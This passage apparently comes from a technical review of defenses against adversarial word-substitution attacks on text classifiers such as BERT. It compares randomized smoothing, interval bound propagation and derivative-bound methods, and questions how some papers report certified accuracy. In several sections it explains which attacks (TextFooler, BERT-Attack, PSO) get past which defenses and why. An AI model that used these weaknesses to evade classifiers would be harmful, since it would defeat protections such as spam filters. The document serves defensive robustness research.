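The paper's introduction claims an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, "a 64% improvement" over the best earlier methods. Most of that difference arises because SAFER offers no certificate for the four attacks that reorder, insert or delete words, so it scores zero on them. On substitution, the paper's method leads SAFER by 1.5 points.

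Later methods have mostly changed how the copies are made or extended smoothing to new tasks. *MaskPure* (2024) hides words, then fills the gaps before classifying the text. On AG News, it certified robustness to one altered word with 96.2% clean accuracy while hiding 30% of the words, whereas RanMASK hid 40%. MaskPure certified robustness to at most two altered words, compared with five for RanMASK.

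*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, hiding some words and replacing them with similar ones. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect systems that rank texts, such as search engines. An attacker of these systems wants to move a document up the list, not change its label.

### Averaging scores or counting votes

SAFER and RanMASK were designed for voting, but the 2021 benchmark's main comparison averages the classifier's raw scores (logits) across the copies. Voting and averaging can give different answers. If the classifier assigns the label "negative" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 on three copies, "negative" wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is only 0.38.

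Li and colleagues tested both rules with BERT on AG News. Under TextFooler, the results were:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Undefended BERT had an accuracy of 19.1%. RanMASK at 5% masking did barely better with averaging, but switching to voting more than tripled its accuracy. At 90% masking, the switch added only ten points.

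The benchmark's voting scores may come from a different setup. The RanMASK journal paper, which shares several authors with the benchmark, reports the same 78.6% and 68.6% and the same attack success rates. But in that paper, SAFER used TextFooler's own synonym table, which the benchmark does not allow, and undefended BERT scored only 5.6%. Its averaging scores also differ from the benchmark's, at 26.1% for SAFER and 13.2% for RanMASK with 5% masking. Voting still raises accuracy by more than 50 points for both defenses, so the general pattern is the same, but the exact gains in the benchmark are uncertain.

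Voting helps because it hides small changes in probability from a score-based attacker. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" an average probability of 0.97 across the 100 copies of the example review. Deleting "terrible" lowers the average to 0.88, while deleting "plot" lowers it only to 0.96, so the attacker knows which word to change. With voting, either deletion may leave all 100 copies labeled "negative". The attacker then sees a score of 100% each time and can't rank the words.

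The same thing happens when the attacker tries substitutes. If replacing "terrible" with "horrific" makes the classifier a little less certain on every copy but changes no votes, the greedy search finds no improvement and keeps "terrible". It rejects "dreary" as a substitute for "dull" for the same reason. Making both substitutions might have changed the answer, but the search never tries them together.

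Zeng and colleagues used entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote, to measure how divided the votes were on 1,000 AG News texts. Average entropy was 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK at 5% masking and 0.587 at 90%. An average of 0.006 is about what would result if nine texts in ten had a unanimous vote and the rest had one dissenting vote in 100. At 90% masking, the votes are much more divided, so an attacker can use the vote shares to guide its word substitutions. This is consistent with the much smaller gain from voting at that masking rate.

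Results at different masking rates are further evidence that much of the gain comes from hidden scores rather than a more robust classifier. At 5% masking, only 2 words of a 44-word text are masked, so a single altered word remains visible in 42 out of 44 copies. RanMASK can certify nothing in that case, but with voting it scores higher under TextFooler than it does at 90% masking. As the masking rate rises from 5%, accuracy with voting drops sharply and then climbs again. Accuracy with averaging generally rises and is highest at 90%. A defender who used only the voting results might therefore choose 5% masking, which provides almost no guarantee.

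*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), whose method uses gradients to choose which words to hide, reports a related problem. A model that instead hid words at random resisted attacks best when it classified a single masked copy of the text, and it became more vulnerable as it averaged more copies. A single random copy gives noisy answers that can mislead an attacker, and averaging reduces that noise. The paper concludes that most of the random model's apparent robustness came from obstructing the attack.

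### Which rule makes a fair comparison?

Li and colleagues recommend averaging for research comparisons. Voting forces an attacker to rely on labels alone, and they knew of no effective attack on voting defenses. A voting defense could therefore score well under TextFooler simply because TextFooler was the wrong attack. Other defenses in the benchmark reveal detailed scores, so the comparison would favor a voting defense for giving the attacker less information.

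But a real service may reveal only its final label. A spam filter, for example, can deliver or block a message without showing the sender a probability. Hiding the scores is then a realistic protection, and according to both papers, voting should help considerably in practice. Voting also has the advantage that the certificates apply to it. Each copy contributes one vote, so the copies that an attack affects can change the result only by their share of the total. Raw scores have no such limit, and a few extreme ones can outweigh the rest. The benchmark averaged raw scores, so it tested versions of SAFER and RanMASK that their proofs don't cover.

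Even so, the gap between 78.6% and 19.1% isn't a fair measure of SAFER's advantage over undefended BERT, because a service can hide BERT's scores just as easily, without making any copies. If attackers see only labels, the two classifiers should be compared under the same hard-label attack.

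## What do guarantees computed through the network prove?

SAFER and RanMASK certify a text by counting votes, without looking inside the classifier. A defender who has the classifier's parameters can instead calculate how far its scores could move under every permitted substitution. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used interval bound propagation (IBP) to do this. With a shallow network, it certified about three quarters of IMDB reviews against substitutes from a fixed list. The papers on two recent methods, GBM and S-GBT, claim much higher certified accuracy, but the figures they give are accuracies under attack.

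### A box pushed through two layers

IBP starts with the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and its substitutes. For coordinate j of word i, the box runs from ℓ_ij to u_ij, where

ℓ_ij = min_(w ∈ S_i) v(w)_j and u_ij = max_(w ∈ S_i) v(w)_j.

S_i is the word's synonym set, including the word itself, and v(w)_j is coordinate j of the vector for w. Each layer of the network then turns the intervals it receives into intervals for its own outputs. If a linear layer computes a·x + b, the result lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

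μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2.

A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the interval from ℓ to u into the interval from max(0, ℓ) to max(0, u).

Suppose a review consists of the single word "dull", and the vectors are those from the earlier convex hull example: (0, 0) for "dull", (4, 2) for "boring" and (2, 4) for "dreary". The first layer computes p = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and q = x₂ − x₁ + 1. For p, the center is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and r is 2 + 2 = 4, so the interval runs from −3 to 5. The last layer computes the score 4 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), and the classifier gives the correct label if the score is above zero.

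| Quantity | "dull" | "boring" | "dreary" | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| p | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 to 5 |
| q | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 to 5 |
| ReLU(p) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| ReLU(q) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 5 |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 1 | −6 to 4 |

The classifier is right for all three words, but IBP can't certify the review because the interval for the score includes negative numbers. This is partly because the box contains the point (4, 0), where the score would be −1, even though no word lies there. IBP also treats the inputs to each layer as if they varied independently, so the interval includes scores that no point in the box can produce. A score of −6 would require p and q to both equal 5, but they always add up to 2.

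These errors tend to build up. From the input to the score, the intervals are 4, 8, 5 and 10 wide, while the actual values for the three words span 4, 4, 3 and 1.

### Training the network to be provable

Jia and colleagues train the network to keep its intervals narrow. Their objective for each text is

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss),

where IBP supplies the upper bound and κ rises to 0.8 on IMDB. In the example above, training might move the two synonyms to a fifth of their distance from "dull". The box would then be 0.8 wide, the interval for the score would run from 0.4 to 3.6, and IBP could certify the review.

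The network also learns a transformation of the word vectors and applies it before computing the boxes. Without this step, certified accuracy for a CNN never exceeded 52.2% on the development texts. Training also works better when the boxes start small and grow gradually. When Jia and colleagues used full-sized boxes from the start, certified accuracy on those texts fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler model that averages the word vectors.

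The final tests compared certified accuracy with accuracy under 40 rounds of the genetic attack. On SNLI sentence pairs, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

| Dataset and model | Training | Genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, CNN | Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, averaged vectors | IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
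| IMDB, LSTM | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed vectors | IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention model | IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The CNN's robust accuracy on the 1,000 tested reviews must therefore lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. No attack using the permitted substitutes could push accuracy on these reviews below 74.2%. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

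For the CNN trained with random substitutions, the limits are much further apart, at 0.3% and 35.2%. A low certified accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is easy to attack, because the intervals may be too wide. IBP is most informative about networks trained with it.

Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB network reached only 86% on its training texts, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might.

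They also examined the reviews that the CNN classified correctly until the genetic attack altered them. The IBP-trained network had usually been unsure of these reviews before the attack. It gave the correct label a probability above 70% in 14% of them, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Against the IBP-trained network, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, which suggests that training had nearly eliminated the combined effect of many small changes.

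### What the certificate covers

An attacker in this test may change every word of a review, but may replace each word only with one of its eight nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings. A language model also removes neighbors that fit the context poorly. Even so, the median review has 10^31 variants. The 2021 benchmark lets an attacker change only 10% of the words in an IMDB review, but choose from up to 50 substitutes for each. Neither set of variants contains the other, so a certificate for the first doesn't guarantee robustness to the second.

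A network can also get certificates by relying on words that the attacker can't change. To limit this, Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted embeddings. But 24,389 of the remaining words have no neighbors close enough to serve as substitutes, so the network may still rely on those. This is reasonable when a review's sentiment depends on such a word. If the word is only incidentally associated with good or bad reviews, the network may get certificates by using a poor method of classifying them.

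Merging all linked synonyms would make certification trivial, but Jia and colleagues found that a single group would then contain 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Limiting the number of changes

The boxes allow every word to change at once, so they are larger than necessary if the attacker may change only a few. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with a smaller region that covers up to δ changes.

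The review "The plot was dull and the acting terrible" had four replaceable words with three substitutes each, so there are 12 ways to change one word. To cover two changes, the method takes these 12 altered texts and doubles each one's distance from the original. If d₁ and d₂ are the shifts caused by two substitutions, then

x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂).

A text with both substitutions is therefore the average of two of the stretched points. The convex hull of the original and the 12 stretched points contains all the texts with one change and all 54 with two. For the first layer, IBP only has to evaluate these 13 points and record the lowest and highest value of each output. From the second layer on, it uses ordinary intervals.

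Huang and colleagues note that a defender could in theory find robust accuracy exactly by checking every variant. They call the result oracle accuracy. Their example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors, even when each wrong letter must be near the right one on the keyboard. Checking every variant is possible for one short sentence but quickly becomes impractical.

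### Why IBP doesn't reach BERT

Both groups used small networks, and Huang and colleagues chose shallow ones to make this kind of training easier. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so if each layer only doubled the width of the intervals, they would be 4,096 times as wide at the end. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which introduced CISS, lists IBP's result with BERT as "N.A." and explains that the bounds grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use.

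BERT also relies heavily on attention, which gives each word a weight and makes the weights add up to one. Jia and colleagues derived interval formulas for attention and used them in a small model. For word c, with an attention score between ℓ_c and u_c, the highest possible weight is

exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ_(j≠c) exp(ℓ_j) ).

If two words both have scores between 0 and 1, this formula gives each a maximum weight of about 0.73. Either weight can reach that maximum, but both can't at once because the weights must add up to 1. The next layer's bounds depend only on the separate intervals, so they have to cover this impossible case too.

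LSTMs have a similar problem because they pass information from word to word, which makes the chain of calculations long. This probably explains why the LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy on IMDB. But Jia and colleagues reached 100% certified accuracy on an artificial task that required an LSTM to remember the first word of a sequence of up to 10 words.

### Bounding the derivatives

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how fast a network's outputs can change instead of tracking intervals for each text. A Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) M has one entry for each pair of an output F_i and an input coordinate x_j. The entry M_ij is at least as large as the derivative of F_i with respect to x_j anywhere in the permitted region. If a substitution shifts the input by δ, it follows that

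|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

Suppose one row of M is (0.5, 0.2). Replacing "dull" with "boring" shifts the vector by (4, 2), so the output changes by at most 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. To make such changes smaller, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all entries of M to the training loss. On IMDB, this reduced the sum from 96.50 to 45.33 for a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and from about 10,475 to 4,010 for a CNN.

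The inequality is sound, but a certificate for a text needs another step. If F gives the scores of the labels and D_j is the most that any permitted substitution can change coordinate j, the correct label y is safe when, for every other label c,

F_y(x) − F_c(x) > Σ_j (M_yj + M_cj) D_j.

An average IMDB review has 208 words, each represented by 300 numbers, so the sum covers 62,400 coordinates. Even small entries in M could add up to more than the gap between the scores. A sum of 45.33 instead of 96.50 means that the BiLSTM became less sensitive, but we can't tell from it whether any particular review would pass this test.

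Bouri and Saoud also compute M for only part of each classifier. For the CNN, the matrix covers the features extracted from the text but not the final layer that turns them into label scores. For the BiLSTM, it covers only the last cell in each direction. Most words influence that cell through earlier cells, and the matrix doesn't bound the combined effect of those earlier cells. A defender would have to extend the bound through the remaining parts of the classifier before using it to certify a text.

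### Adding second derivatives

A year later, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first derivatives change. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T has an entry T_ijk for each output and each pair of input coordinates, and the inequality becomes

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_(j,k) T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

This inequality is the GBM bound plus a term that is never negative, so for a given network the GBM bound is always at least as tight, although Bouri and colleagues describe the new guarantee as tighter. If every entry of T in the example is 0.05, the extra term is ½ × 0.05 × (4 + 2)² = 0.9, and the limit rises from 2.4 to 3.3. Training with the new penalty may still make the network smoother.

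Second derivatives could tighten the bound if the first term used the actual derivatives at the original text instead of their largest values anywhere. If both derivatives were 0.1 in the example, the limit would be 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. But this version requires a smooth network, and the CNN in the paper isn't smooth. It keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so its derivatives can jump when a different part of the text produces that response.

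### Accuracy under attack reported as certified accuracy

Bouri and Saoud write that GBM reaches 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than IBP. In their results, 84.3% is GBM's accuracy under the PSO attack with both the CNN and the BiLSTM. IBP's accuracy under the same attack is 67.6% with the BiLSTM, 16.7 points lower.

The S-GBT paper also presents accuracy under attack as certified accuracy. Its 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, is the CNN's accuracy under the PSO attack. The claimed improvement of 23.4 points is the difference between that figure and GBM's 67.3% under the same attack. The evaluation sections of both papers define only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The appendices contain proofs of the inequalities, and the GBM paper's also has training settings and algorithms, but neither reports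 how many texts the bounds could certify.

The figures are therefore upper bounds presented as lower bounds. In GBM's other results, for example, the CNN's accuracy on IMDB was 84.3% under PSO but 76.3% under PWWS and 76.6% under the genetic attack. If the permitted substitutes included those PWWS used, certified accuracy on the same texts could not exceed 76.3%.

As an empirical defense, GBM did well in its developers' tests. With GBM, the CNN kept 90.2% clean accuracy on IMDB, compared with 81.7% with IBP. Its lead over IBP under PWWS and the genetic attack was less than a percentage point, too small to mean much with 1,000 texts. On Yahoo! Answers, GBM led the next-best defense by 3.0 to 6.7 points, depending on the model and attack. Training a BiLSTM on IMDB took 25 seconds per epoch with GBM and nearly five minutes with IBP.

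GBM was less effective at protecting S4, a newer kind of network for long sequences. With GBM, S4's accuracy on IMDB was 52.6% under TextFooler, 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO. Bouri and Saoud had no other defense of S4 to compare GBM with, since they believe theirs is the first study of S4's resistance to these attacks.

### Which texts count?

S-GBT's accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers is impossible as a share of all texts, because its clean accuracy is only 63.3%. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that the classifier had first labeled correctly, so their figure is one minus the attack success rate. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives an estimate for all texts:

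0.633 × 90.7% ≈ 57.4%.

Bouri and Saoud, by contrast, say they randomly sampled their 1,000 test texts and mention no such filter. Their IBP results also suggest that they counted all texts. Jia and colleagues, who did count all texts, found that an IBP-trained CNN had 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, and Bouri and Saoud list 76.0%. If they had counted only texts classified correctly before the attack, the figure should have been about 93%. GBM's own figures very probably cover all texts too.

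On this basis, S-GBT falls below GBM on both datasets and with both models. The results under PSO are:

| Dataset and model | S-GBT clean | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT, all texts | GBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

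The same is true under PWWS and the genetic attack, although on IMDB with a BiLSTM the gap under PWWS is only 0.7 percentage points (76.1% to 76.8%). Bouri and colleagues put their results beside rows identical to those in the GBM paper, so the change in the metric looks like a gain in robustness.

Their explanation for the gains is also doubtful. They argue that limiting second derivatives helps most against PSO because PSO searches for combinations of substitutions that reinforce each other. But S-GBT classified more texts correctly under PSO than under PWWS in all four cases, so PSO was the weaker attack here. Some of the listed gains also don't match the reported scores. For the CNN on IMDB under PWWS, S-GBT scored 80.3% and GBM 76.3%, a gain of 4.0 points, but the paper lists it as 5.7.

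### Baselines from a different attack

Bouri and Saoud's largest claim about BERT is 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler with GBM, compared with 92.1% on clean text. The GBM matrices don't cover BERT's layers. In at least one version, Bouri and Saoud freeze BERT and feed its output to a BiLSTM trained with GBM. A substitution can change BERT's vectors for many words before they reach the part of the classifier that GBM regularizes.

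The comparison also mixes attack settings. Bouri and Saoud tested GBM on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, which don't cap the share of changed words. Their figures for undefended BERT and TA-VAT appear to come from Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, which capped that share at 10%. Undefended BERT has the same accuracies in both papers, 92.1% on clean text and 10.3% under attack, and TA-VAT's 28.0% is almost the same as the benchmark's 28.2%.

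That difference gave GBM's attacker more freedom, so a loss of only 1.5 points is surprising. The reviews may have come from an attack on a different model. Bouri and Saoud chose their settings to match those of Text-CRS, which its developers had tested on texts altered to fool undefended classifiers. If GBM was tested on texts of that kind, its 90.6% can't be compared with the benchmark's accuracy under attack. Running TextFooler directly against the GBM-trained model under the benchmark's limits would give a comparable figure.

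At least one baseline figure also seems to be a copying error. Bouri and Saoud list SAFER at 9.5%, which would make it slightly worse than no defense. The benchmark's figure is 39.5%, so they probably dropped the first digit. With the correct figure, SAFER would move from last place among the defenses to fourth, behind GBM, Text-CRS and FreeLB++.

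## How did the defenses rank under the same attacks?

The 2021 benchmark tested eleven defenses on BERT against the same three attacks under the same limits. The table gives accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset. For these results, SAFER and RanMASK average raw scores instead of counting votes, and RanMASK hides 90% of the words on AG News.

| Defense | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
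|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| ADA | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD-K | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
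| DNE | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

Adversarial data augmentation (ADA) trains on attacked texts, so it requires knowing the attack in advance. MixADA also trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples to cover more of the possible substitutions.

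Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, compared with 19.1% and 10.3% for undefended BERT. It had the highest score in five of the six columns. Li and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier method by 13.6 points under TextFooler on AG News, but that is its lead over RanMASK. ADA scored slightly higher than RanMASK, and FreeLB++ beat it by 12.9 points.

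FreeLB++ also had an advantage because its developers looked at accuracy under these same attacks when they studied the number of training steps, while the other defenses largely kept the settings from their original papers. PGD-K would have ranked second under TextFooler on AG News if it too had been trained without a norm bound, so the lead of FreeLB++ comes partly from dropping the bound.

### Which gaps are larger than chance?

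If a classifier withstands the attack on a share p of n randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A score of 31.8% on 1,000 texts has a 95% margin of error of 2.9 points either way. If each defense was tested on its own random sample, the margin for the difference between two such scores is about 4.1 points.

Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT and SAFER all scored between 31.0% and 31.8%. That range is only eight texts, too few to rank the four. DNE and ASCC scored about three points lower, which is also within the margin. ADA, RanMASK and MixADA form another group, between 37.5% and 38.6%. FreeLB++ is clearly ahead of all the others.

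The comparison is more precise if all the defenses faced the same 1,000 texts, because a difficult text then counts against each of them. In that case, the margin of error depends on how many texts one defense gets right and the other gets wrong. If InfoBERT and DNE disagreed on 200 texts, for example, the margin would be 2.8 points, and InfoBERT's lead of 3.1 would just exceed it. But a gap of eight texts would be meaningful only if two defenses disagreed on no more than 16, which is unlikely for methods as different as SAFER and TA-VAT.

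Smaller samples make such comparisons much less reliable. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) used 1,000 texts from AG News but only 200 from IMDB, because attacks on long reviews take many queries. With 200 texts, a score of 30% has a margin of error of more than six percentage points.

These margins account only for the choice of test texts, not the effect of retraining a model. The benchmark lists PGD-K at 39.4% under BERT-Attack in the main comparison but at 31.5% in the norm-bound experiment with a bound of 0.01. Other settings may have differed between the two experiments, but a nearly eight-point gap for the same method is a reason not to read much into gaps of four or five points.

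### The ranking changes with the attack

BERT-Attack was the weakest of the three attacks against undefended BERT on AG News, but the most effective against FreeLB++. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, and six other defenses scored higher, led by RanMASK at 49.5%. Only RanMASK's lead over FreeLB++ is larger than the margin of error. FreeLB++ beat ordinary FreeLB by about 20 points under TextFooler and 23 under TextBugger, but was no better than it under BERT-Attack.

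ASCC's rank varies even more across attacks. On AG News it ranked fifth of the eleven under TextBugger, tenth under TextFooler and last under BERT-Attack. A paper that tested the defenses with only one attack could have placed ASCC near the middle or at the bottom, depending on the attack it used.

On IMDB, FreeLB++ beat most existing defenses by a large margin under all attackers, but not SAFER. It led SAFER by 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack, and only the TextFooler lead is larger than the margin of error. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that FreeLB++ beats all existing defenses "by a large margin under all attackers".

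A defender can't choose the attack, so the lowest of a defense's three scores is more useful than the highest. By this measure, FreeLB++ leads narrowly on both datasets and is the only defense that does well on both. Its lowest score on AG News is 41.8%, compared with 38.6% for ADA and 37.9% for RanMASK. On IMDB, its lowest is 39.9%, compared with 38.5% for SAFER. These three defenses each do worse on the other dataset. On IMDB, ADA's lowest score is 7.4% and RanMASK's is 18.0%, while SAFER's lowest on AG News is 31.8%.

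### Why is IMDB harder?

Most defenses scored lower on IMDB than on AG News. Li and colleagues suggest this is because longer texts give the attacker more options. If the attacker changes the maximum number of words and has 50 substitutes for each, an average IMDB review has about 10^64 variants and an average AG News item has about 10^33.

The two datasets also differ in their task, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, compared short and long reviews within IMDB, using the benchmark's limits. For most of the defenses they tested, TextFooler succeeded more often as the reviews got longer. InfoBERT and FreeLB++ almost never withstood it on reviews longer than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). An average score of around 45% on IMDB may therefore hide a large difference between short reviews, which FreeLB++ often protects,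 and long ones.

The exception was RSMI, which combines randomized smoothing with masking and did better on longer reviews. A long review repeats its opinion, and a classifier that sees many randomly altered copies may be able to use that repetition. This could also be why SAFER, another smoothing method, did better under TextFooler on IMDB (39.5%) than on AG News (31.8%), although undefended BERT did much worse on IMDB. The limit on changed words also helps, because the attacker can change at most one word in ten on IMDB, compared with three in ten on AG News.

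### Why RanMASK and SAFER change places

RanMASK beat SAFER by six points under TextFooler on AG News but lost to it by more than 17 points on IMDB. The most likely reason is the share of words RanMASK masks. Li and colleagues don't report the masking rate they used on IMDB, but they generally followed the original papers, and RanMASK's developers masked 30% of words on that dataset. At that rate, with averaged scores, the developers measured 23.5% accuracy, close to the benchmark's 22.0%, although they used a different model.

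Masking 90% of the words in an average news item leaves 4 of its 44 words visible in each copy. If the attacker has changed 13 words, about one of them remains visible on average. Masking 30% of the words in an average review leaves about 146 of its 208 words visible in each copy, including about 15 of the 21 that the attacker may change, so masking can't do much against the attack.

Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK did much better on IMDB, with 36.0%, and was about level with SAFER. RanMASK trains the classifier on masked texts, so when BERT-Attack masks a word to measure its importance, the score may barely change and reveal little about which words to change. If so, RanMASK's two best results under BERT-Attack are partly due to how the attack chooses words. The benchmark doesn't appear to have tested this, but it would be easy to check by making BERT-Attack delete words instead of masking them.

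SAFER's result on IMDB may also overstate its robustness. Li and colleagues used 100 copies of each text on AG News but only 16 on IMDB, and averaging over fewer copies makes the scores noisier. TextFooler needed an average of 1,702 queries per review against SAFER and 488 against undefended BERT, which is consistent with noise making useful substitutions harder to find. Noise can't fully explain the result, though, because RanMASK also used 16 copies.

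RanMASK's IMDB figures are also inconsistent. Dividing accuracy under attack by one minus the attack success rate gives the classifier's accuracy on the 1,000 texts before the attack. For RanMASK, this comes to about 86.5% for all three attacks, but the benchmark lists its clean accuracy as 92.3%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the two figures probably come from different settings. On AG News, the same calculation matches the listed clean accuracy.

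### Did the order hold when others ran the test?

Li, Zhou and colleagues came closest to repeating the benchmark. They used its limits and three attacks, trained each model with five random seeds and averaged the results. They also added the model RoBERTa and the dataset QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For QNLI, they let the attacker change 20% of the words. Their scores for InfoBERT and FreeLB++ differ from those in the 2021 benchmark, so they evidently reran these defenses instead of copying the figures.

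Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, ran a similar test on IMDB and on SST-2, the set of short film reviews. They kept the limits on similarity and synonyms, capped changed words at 10% on IMDB and 15% on SST-2, and used BAE in place of BERT-Attack. They list no cap on queries. Under TextFooler, the three models that appear in all these tests scored as follows:

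| Dataset and model | Tested by | No defense | InfoBERT | FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | Li and colleagues | 19.1% | 31.8% | 51.5% |
| AG News, BERT | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 10.2% | 35.5% | 54.7% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 34.1% | 40.2% | 57.5% |
| IMDB, BERT | Li and colleagues | 10.3% | 19.2% | 45.3% |
| IMDB, BERT | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 7.7% | 29.2% | 44.2% |
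| IMDB, RoBERTa | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 21.3% | 30.9% | 46.0% |
| IMDB, BERT | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 30.7% | 33.0% | 49.8% |
| QNLI, BERT | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 21.5% | 27.8% | 45.6% |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 26.6% | 29.1% | 33.9% |
| SST-2, BERT | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 32.8% | 41.7% | 45.6% |

The order is the same in all ten rows, which is good evidence that the protection FreeLB++ gives against TextFooler isn't due to chance. The size of the gain varies more. On QNLI, FreeLB++ raised accuracy by 24 points with BERT but only 7 with RoBERTa, and under BERT-Attack it gave RoBERTa no gain.

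Li, Zhou and colleagues also found the same weakness in FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack on AG News. With BERT, it scored 44.6%, compared with 56.5% under TextBugger, and every newer defense they tested did better than FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack. With RoBERTa, FreeLB++ scored 55.9% under BERT-Attack, so the weakness may be specific to BERT.

Absolute scores are hard to compare between papers. Undefended BERT kept 10.3% accuracy on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark and 30.7% in the test by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, who cut every review to at most 200 tokens. That may have made the attack harder by leaving less text to change. InfoBERT's score on IMDB differs by ten points between the benchmark and the test by Li, Zhou and colleagues, even though the limits should be the same. A ten-point lead over a defense from another paper may therefore come entirely from differences between the tests.

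Zhu, Gu and colleagues also tested more of the original defenses, and their ranking partly differed from the benchmark's. On IMDB under TextFooler, DNE scored 14.9% and ASCC 22.2%, both well below undefended BERT, though both were above it in the 2021 benchmark. TextFooler also needed fewer queries against DNE than against undefended BERT, whereas in the benchmark it needed more than twice as many. That would fit DNE running without its random copies at test time. TA-VAT was the best of the older methods, at 37.8%.

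FreeLB++ stood out from the other defenses only with enough training steps. With 10 steps, it scored 39.5% on IMDB, less than two points above TA-VAT. With 30 steps, it reached 49.8%, and increasing to 50 steps barely improved the score.

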